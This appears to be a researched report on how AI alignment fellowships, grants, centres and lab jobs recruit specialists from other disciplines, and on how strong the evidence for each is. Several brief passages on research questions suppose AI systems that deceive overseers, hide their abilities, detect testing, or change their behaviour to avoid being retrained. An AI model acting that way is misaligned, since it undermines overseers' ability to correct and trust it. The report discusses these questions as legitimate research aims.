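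This work is too new to judge by how much other researchers have used it. In a progress report, PIRAMID offered its results so far as evidence that the approach is viable and set targets for the next 6–12 months. PrincInt acknowledges that fully reverse-engineering an AI system is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, so the physics research could succeed without solving alignment.

The best early result came from a similar approach. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues studied what a transformer, the usual kind of language model, stores internally as it reads. When a hidden process with three states produces a sequence of symbols, an ideal predictor tracks how likely each state is at every step. The researchers found these probabilities laid out inside the network in the geometric pattern the theory predicted. PIBBSS (2024) listed the paper among its outputs and reported that it was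 that year's most upvoted research post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The upvotes show that alignment researchers noticed the work, but not that any developer used it.

Shai is a neuroscientist with a doctorate from Caltech, and his co-author Paul Riechers is a theoretical physicist. They founded Simplex, a research organisation that studies how AI systems represent the world. They are among the clearest examples of specialists who moved into alignment and stayed. However, adding up programmes' successes could count Simplex twice, because MATS's *Paul Reichers* lists Riechers as an alumnus of a different fellowship and gives the founding of Simplex as his achievement.

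### Does physics transfer better than other disciplines?

PrincInt's choice suggests that physics, mathematics and parts of neuroscience are easier to apply to alignment than most of the disciplines it invited. A neural network is a system of many interacting parts that researchers can measure and rerun, which is close to what physicists already study. Voting theorists had a similar advantage, because both fields already treated comparisons and rankings as mathematical objects. Philosophy is a stronger contrast with physics than social theory is, because philosophers were the largest group in 2022 and the organisation still built its own research division around physics.

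Other explanations are at least as plausible:

- **Recruitment.** Few social theorists ever took part, so the fellowship hardly tested their disciplines. The organisers said in 2024 that they still expected social systems to offer valuable lessons, but had gained more traction with people who study natural ones.
- **Leadership.** Post titles on the Alignment Forum show that the organisation announced a new executive team and board in about September 2024. The move towards narrower research had begun the year before, but the new leaders may have influenced which subject it settled on.
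- **The people already there.** Several affiliates hired to test research directions went on to lead PIRAMID. An organisation that had hired different affiliates might have chosen a different discipline.
- **Funding.** After the 2024 fellowship, the organisers planned to look for money tied to specific research directions, which is easier to raise for a technical programme than for a general invitation to other disciplines.

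Physicists also had trouble communicating with alignment researchers. In April 2026, PrincInt held a workshop for physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers. PrincInt reported that many participants only partly understood what AI safety research includes, and that differences in language and academic culture remained. Several discussions turned into seminars. Many people said they would like to collaborate or change direction, but saying so at the end of a workshop requires no commitment.

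PrincInt has also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts for mathematicians with the Fields Institute in Toronto, working on the mathematics of interpretability at CAD $70,000–90,000 a year. A two-year post is closer than a three-month fellowship to the doctoral training that seems to reduce the pivot penalty.

The original fellowship continues and still recruits from fields other than physics. PIBBSS (2026) invited applications from philosophy, political theory, linguistics, media studies and the humanities in general for a group in Cape Town running from November 2026 to February 2027.

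### Refine and the search for original ideas

The AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine in 2022 to produce researchers with "radically different agendas" of their own. Participants had no individual mentors. Instead, the organiser, Adam Shimi, discussed general ideas about alignment with them and gave feedback on their work.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* scores the programme at zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a way to help build the field, and one wanted more training first. Shimi noted that the participants had also written about 25 forum posts, and that all five would highly recommend the programme.

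Shimi ended Refine after one cohort because reaching the original target would have taken more effort, and other programmes, especially MATS, were already training conceptual researchers. He also thought his own research on how to approach alignment was more neglected. And he had come to doubt the target, because training people to have new ideas leaves the hardest questions to them.

In a later forum discussion, a commenter who viewed Refine more favourably said it was a bit harsh to judge the programme only by whether it produced new directions. The commenter argued that even a perfect programme would rarely produce them, and that its most common successes would be variations on existing approaches. Arithmetic supports this objection. Even if each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be impressive, there would be a 33% chance that none of the five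 did.

Refine also provides little evidence about recruiting from other disciplines. Shimi advertised mainly to people already connected to effective altruism and the rationalist community, and some participants already worked in alignment. He wrote that he was never going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. Refine was closer to a test of whether newcomers can be original within months and without a mentor.

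### Apprenticeship at MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) matches each fellow with an experienced researcher and usually a project close to that person's work, so fellows need less originality at the start. MATS found that 61% of its summer 2023 fellows attributed at least half of the programme's value to their mentor. Only 13% of these fellows had a doctorate, so MATS mostly trained people at an earlier stage than PIBBSS did.

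MATS has become very competitive, with about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for its summer 2026 programme (MATS, 2026). The scoring for its largest technical track puts applicants from other fields at a disadvantage. Research skill makes up half of the score, but the programme multiplies that half by 0.85 if the applicant's research area is adjacent to the mentor's and by 0.60 if it is distant. An applicant from a distant field with top marks in everything would therefore lose 20% of the total score.

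MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026) finds that these discounts are close to the best possible for predicting which applicants the mentors ranked. They would still look right even if mentors undervalued people from distant fields.

Coding tests may also exclude outsiders for little benefit. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated their work. Mentors rated only the people who were admitted, and almost all of them may have been able to code well enough, so the result doesn't show that a philosopher who can't program would do as well.

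Comparing PIBBSS with MATS can't show whether apprenticeship works better than giving outsiders more freedom, because the two programmes admit different people for different projects. PIBBSS also gives most fellows a mentor, though its organisers found that a few experienced fellows worked well without one. The contrast with Refine mainly suggests that newcomers are more likely to finish something useful in three months if somebody helps them choose a problem.

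### Where fellows go next

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used LinkedIn profiles to examine the careers of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. About 80% still seemed to be working in AI safety.

Clay calls the figure directional. He collected the data with AI tools rather than a survey, and used his own judgement to decide what counted as AI safety. Some of the people were still on a fellowship. He estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who leave the field may be less likely to list a fellowship. If half of the missing alumni still worked in AI safety, the true rate would be about 60–65%.

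The figure also mixes research fellowships with policy and journalism programmes, and Clay didn't break it down by discipline, so a philosopher considering PIBBSS can't use it to estimate their chances. Of the 31 PIBBSS alumni, five had already done another AI safety fellowship, so at least those five were not new to the field.

In a separate survey from 2025, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor (MATS, 2026). MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. If much of the benefit comes from contacts and references, a fellowship could help someone get a job without making them a better researcher. That could still be valuable to an outsider with no contacts in alignment.

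### A comparison with people who nearly got in

The organisers of these programmes mostly evaluated them themselves or asked mentors who had chosen the fellows and helped with the projects. The organisers had reasons to be candid, and those of PIBBSS and Refine were, but they couldn't observe what fellows would have done without the programme. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship already want to work on the subject, and the programmes choose the most promising applicants, so many fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. The same problem affects the philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety.

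A better study would compare fellows who only just got in with applicants who only just missed out. MATS already has much of the data needed. In 2026 its mentors ranked their applicants, and about 63 people ended up on waiting lists. For each mentor, researchers could compare the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers with the highest-ranked applicants who didn't. Two years later, they could count how many in each group worked in alignment, and ask reviewers to rate their research without knowing who had been a fellow.

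The groups might be quite similar at the start, because selection is imprecise. Across three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. MATS also has an earlier cut-off, which sends the 600 or so highest-scoring applicants to the mentors. The comparison would work poorly there, because mentors rarely chose people just above the cut-off, so almost nobody on either side became a fellow.

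Near-misses may still become fellows later, by reapplying or joining a different programme. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of applicants in 2026 had applied before. Researchers should keep all applicants in the groups set by the original decision, then adjust for later fellowships. Suppose 60% of the accepted group and 40% of the near-misses end up in alignment, but 30% of the near-misses took a similar fellowship elsewhere. If that fellowship helped them as much as the original one helped the accepted group, the true effect would be about 29 percentage points (20 divided by 0.7) instead of 20.

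Sample size is a harder problem for PIBBSS. With 63 people in each comparison group, the margin of error on a difference in employment rates would be about 17 percentage points. With ten in each, about as many as one PIBBSS cohort could provide, it would be about 44 points. PIBBSS would need to combine data from several years or share data with other fellowships, and even then it could learn little about any single discipline.

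Organisers could do better still by drawing lots among applicants whom they can't confidently tell apart. Each would have the same chance of a place, so any later difference between those admitted and those turned away would be due to the fellowship or to luck. Organisers would still admit their strongest applicants directly, so the trial would measure the benefit only for borderline candidates. These candidates might gain more than the strongest applicants because they have fewer alternatives, or less because they aren't ready.

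A lottery would show whether a fellowship changes careers, but a funder choosing between disciplines also needs to know whether the same money would achieve more by training computer scientists. To find out, organisers would have to record each applicant's discipline, run lotteries among both computer scientists and people from other fields, and judge both groups' research by the same standard.

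## Grants, centres, meetings and jobs in laboratories

Funders who want help from other disciplines can also pay for meetings, research grants, university centres or jobs in AI laboratories. Meetings help people find collaborators, and grants give them time away from their usual work. A centre gives them colleagues from several disciplines, and a job in a laboratory lets them work alongside the engineers who train models. The evidence is strongest for meetings, because researchers have tested them in randomised experiments.

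### Ninety minutes in the same room

In early 2012, Harvard offered its medical researchers $800,000 in grants for new uses of advanced imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) used these evenings to test whether meeting made researchers more likely to apply together. They randomly assigned 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, then the halves swapped.

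Pairs who sat in the same room were about 75% more likely to later apply for a grant together than pairs who came on the same evening but sat in different rooms (0.28% versus 0.16%). Only 19 same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 of them would probably have done so anyway, so the estimate rests on roughly eight extra collaborations. In the simplest model, it is significant only at the 10% level.

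The extra collaborations came from people who wanted to work on the same medical problem. Going by the published counts, sharing a room raised the chance that two people would apply together from about 0.4% to 1.3% if they had proposed ideas in the same clinical area, such as cancer. If their ideas were in different areas, the chance was about 0.14% either way. For pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician, the chance rose from 0.16% to 0.27%, about the same gain as for other pairs. The numbers are tiny (nine imager–clinician pairs from the same room applied together), but they suggest that people with different skills will team up after a short meeting if they already care about the same problem. An alignment funder might therefore do better with a workshop on how to catch a model that hides its abilities than with a general event on AI and society.

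Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed 306 of the same scientists for six years. The scientists had worn badges that recorded who spoke face to face for at least a minute. Because people choose whom to talk to, the researchers used the random room assignments to isolate the effect of a conversation. They estimated that talking led to 1.2 extra joint papers when two people's clinical areas partly overlapped, and to about one fewer joint paper when the areas were the same.

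The estimate of 1.2 papers is probably too large to take literally, since the average pair wrote only 0.03 papers together. Only about 300 of the 15,817 pairs (1.9%) partly overlapped. If these pairs talked as often as the others did, about two dozen of them had a conversation. Across all pairs, sharing a room had almost no correlation with later joint papers (−0.004).

The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on people in the same clinical area, who were more likely to apply together after meeting but wrote fewer papers together later. Both findings could be true, because a partner who needs little explanation helps when a deadline is a few weeks away, but over six years two people with the same expertise may have less to offer each other or may become rivals.

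Longer meetings don't clearly work better. In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 95 early-career medical researchers from many disciplines either to attend a five-day residential event, where they formed teams and drafted research proposals, or to carry on as usual. Over the next 21 months, both groups gained co-authors at a similar rate. Both had scored near the top of the scale for willingness to collaborate before the event, which left little room for improvement. People who apply for a week of interdisciplinary teamwork are probably keen on it already, and the same is likely true of people who apply to alignment workshops.

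Attendees reported submitting more grant proposals, but Hawk and colleagues counted the 40 people who didn't report a number as having submitted none. If attendees were more likely to answer, that could explain part of the difference.

Nobody has run a trial like these in alignment. The most productive meeting so far may be the December 2023 workshop in Berkeley that led to the position paper on social choice. Its participants shared a specific problem, how to combine conflicting human feedback, and many already worked in computer science. PrincInt's 2026 workshop brought together people from more distant fields and produced mostly expressions of interest. In both medical trials, participants could apply for money to start a project, up to $50,000 at Harvard and up to $4,000 after the five-day events, so a workshop that offers no such funding would probably achieve less. An alignment conference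 could repeat the Harvard experiment cheaply by randomly assigning people to small groups and offering modest grants to new pairs.

### Grants for precisely stated problems

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average about £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole fund.

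Earlier funders had usually described alignment problems and left specialists to work out whether they could help. For example, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) groups $16.6 million of awards by research direction, such as interpretability. UK AISI instead wrote its agenda as a set of questions for each discipline, and its *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own subject. The French version from a Canadian partner, CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement* (2025), lists areas from information theory and cryptography through economics and cognitive science to practical tests of how well people can monitor AI systems, but has no heading for philosophy, law or sociology. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

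A precisely stated problem can help a specialist move into alignment research faster. Suppose an economist studies persuasion, in which a sender decides what to reveal to influence a receiver. One question on the agenda is whether a receiver who knows that an AI is trying to deceive them could get more information out of it, for example by limiting the form its messages can take. The economist can start from a familiar model and doesn't have to read years of forum posts to find an open question, or guess whether alignment researchers would want the answer.

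UK AISI also points out where the usual model does not fit AI. A developer can retrain an AI in response to what it reveals, so an AI that knows this may behave differently to avoid being changed. Economists seldom have to consider a sender whose preferences the receiver can rewrite. Such warnings address one of the main doubts about recruitment, which is whether a discipline's knowledge still applies to AI.

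The economist can also keep citing economics, which makes the move a smaller pivot on the measure Hill and colleagues used. The penalty should therefore be smaller, though nobody has tested this for people who answer questions from an agenda.

Writing such an agenda takes someone who knows both fields. Cecilia Wood, who posted the economics questions, had already worked on alignment during a PIBBSS fellowship. A fixed list also limits what newcomers can contribute. It may leave out the objections of social scientists who think engineers have misunderstood the problem, although UK AISI did invite proposals on questions it hadn't listed.

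### What the Alignment Project has produced

The work of the programme's best-known economists was already unusually close to its agenda, which recommended earlier work by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on information design and on mechanisms that hold up when the designer knows little. UK AISI published the agenda's questions in August 2025 and announced the economists' award in February 2026. Their paper on mechanism design for AI followed in September. Bergemann and colleagues thank the Alignment Project in it for funding, and Wood, Gillian Hadfield and Rubi Hudson, who had run the 2022 reading group for economists, for helpful conversations. People who knew both fields may have helped as much as the funding did.

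The paper shows that leading specialists can produce relevant work soon after a grant, but not that the grant was necessary. Fudenberg and Liang published their model of a hostile AI in 2025, before UK AISI made its awards, so economic theorists were already becoming interested. Bergemann and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary, and all its results are theoretical.

Other grants went to people at varying distances from alignment:

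- Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, both economists, won funding to study misalignment and trust between people and AI, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).
- Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.
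- Ben Van Roy, who works on management science and engineering at Stanford, is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. He and his colleague Ramesh Johari also belong to a project led by the statistician John Duchi on what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences, as Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes.
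- Three machine-learning researchers in Germany received money for five people to work full time for two years on whether models can tell when someone is testing them, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

The number of grants therefore does not equal the number of recruits. Ganguli had already received alignment funding in the round Good Ventures lists for 2022, and another award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A fairer measure would count only grantees who had not worked on alignment before.

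The programme has also supported experiments on training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the economists' paper, acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. No developer is yet known to have changed how it trains models because of either paper, though such a change within a few months would be surprising.

UK AISI could learn more by following the 41 shortlisted applicants it didn't fund. Staff helped everyone on the shortlist improve their plans, so funded and unfunded applicants received some of the same support. If most of the unfunded economists and mathematicians carried on with alignment anyway, the agenda and the advice might have mattered more than the money. The two groups would still differ, because reviewers presumably funded the proposals they thought were strongest.

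The programme has not been dependable enough to support a career change. In February 2026, UK AISI said that applications for another round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. An economist with a permanent post can wait for the next opportunity, but the gap could end the alignment work of someone who has left philosophy or physics on a two-year grant.

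### The Future of Humanity Institute

Centres are meant to outlast grants and bring different disciplines together every day, but they often can't offer researchers a secure job. Lane and colleagues point out that university departments usually control salaries, tenure and office space, and Cummings and Kiesler found that most interdisciplinary centres can't hire permanent faculty.

The most important example in alignment is the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, but its researchers also included mathematicians, a computational neuroscientist and a political scientist. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) there, and the book introduced many readers to the alignment problem.

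The institute also affected how companies test their models. In 2021, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans at Oxford and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a language model repeats common falsehoods. OpenAI and Meta later reported their models' scores on it. Evans has a doctorate in philosophy, so someone trained in another discipline helped produce a tool that developers used. The work drew on both a university centre and a co-author inside a company, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

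The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to the closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In the institute's final report, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg blamed a mismatch between a small, fast-moving group and the university's slow procedures. He wrote that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. He also faulted the institute for not investing enough in its relationship with the faculty.

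Oxford said it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It praised the institute's contribution to an emerging field but gave no specific reason for closing it. The public therefore knows much more about the staff's view than the faculty's, and the faculty may have had good reasons that it never published.

On either account, a centre that belongs to one discipline's faculty depends on that faculty's goodwill. More donations could not have saved the institute while it was barred from raising money. Its AI governance programme had become an independent organisation in 2021 and survived the closure. An independent group can hire and raise money as it likes, but it loses the university's reputation and doctoral students, which help attract academics from other fields. An alignment funder considering a new centre should probably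 find out who can stop it from hiring before considering how many disciplines it will include.

### Inside a company or outside it

The clearest changes in practice so far have come from specialists inside AI companies, who can try an idea on a real model without first persuading anyone to read a paper. They include Long Ouyang at OpenAI, who trained in psychology, and the philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith at Anthropic. Philosophers, voting theorists and economists outside the companies have written many more papers, but there is little evidence that developers have adopted their methods.

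This comparison exaggerates the benefit of a company job. Companies tend to hire people who already know machine learning or alignment, and those people would probably have been more influential than most wherever they worked. The outsiders also studied different questions. A fair test would compare similar specialists working on similar problems inside and outside a company, and nobody has done one. TruthfulQA suggests that an outsider can also reach developers if they have a collaborator at a company and produce something easy to use.

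The drawback of working inside a company is that the employer can object to what a researcher publishes. In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and didn't meet Google's standards. Gebru said the company then fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

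One of her co-authors, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, didn't need Google's permission to publish, and the paper came out in 2021 with Bender's name first. This is only one case, and the dispute was about AI ethics rather than alignment, but it is close to a direct comparison of researchers inside and outside a company, because both wrote the same paper. A psychologist or economist who found that their employer's training method misled users could face a similar conflict.

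Funding the same person outside an AI company doesn't guarantee independence either. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. This doesn't mean the companies influenced the awards. UK AISI ran the assessment, using expert reviewers and a moderation board, so a researcher paid through the fund is more independent of OpenAI than an employee is. But a grantee who hopes for further funding or needs access to a company's unreleased models may still hesitate to criticise it.

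Government laboratories and joint appointments could combine access to models with an academic career, but there are too few examples to show whether they do. UK AISI says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models. Konstantinos Voudouris can study alignment there without working for a developer. Andrew Koh, a co-author of the September paper, lists posts at Columbia University and Google DeepMind.

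### How strong the evidence is for each

Meetings have the strongest evidence, because two groups of researchers tested them in randomized trials. The benefits were small, and they were in grant applications rather than in how developers train models. Jobs in laboratories have the next strongest evidence. Several specialists in these jobs have influenced training directly, but they were already well suited to the work.

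The evidence for centres and for grants is weaker, since each depends mostly on one example in alignment. The evidence for centres is slightly stronger, because the Future of Humanity Institute had 19 years to produce something developers used, whereas the Alignment Project announced its first awards less than a year ago. That could easily reverse as the Alignment Project's 60 projects publish results.
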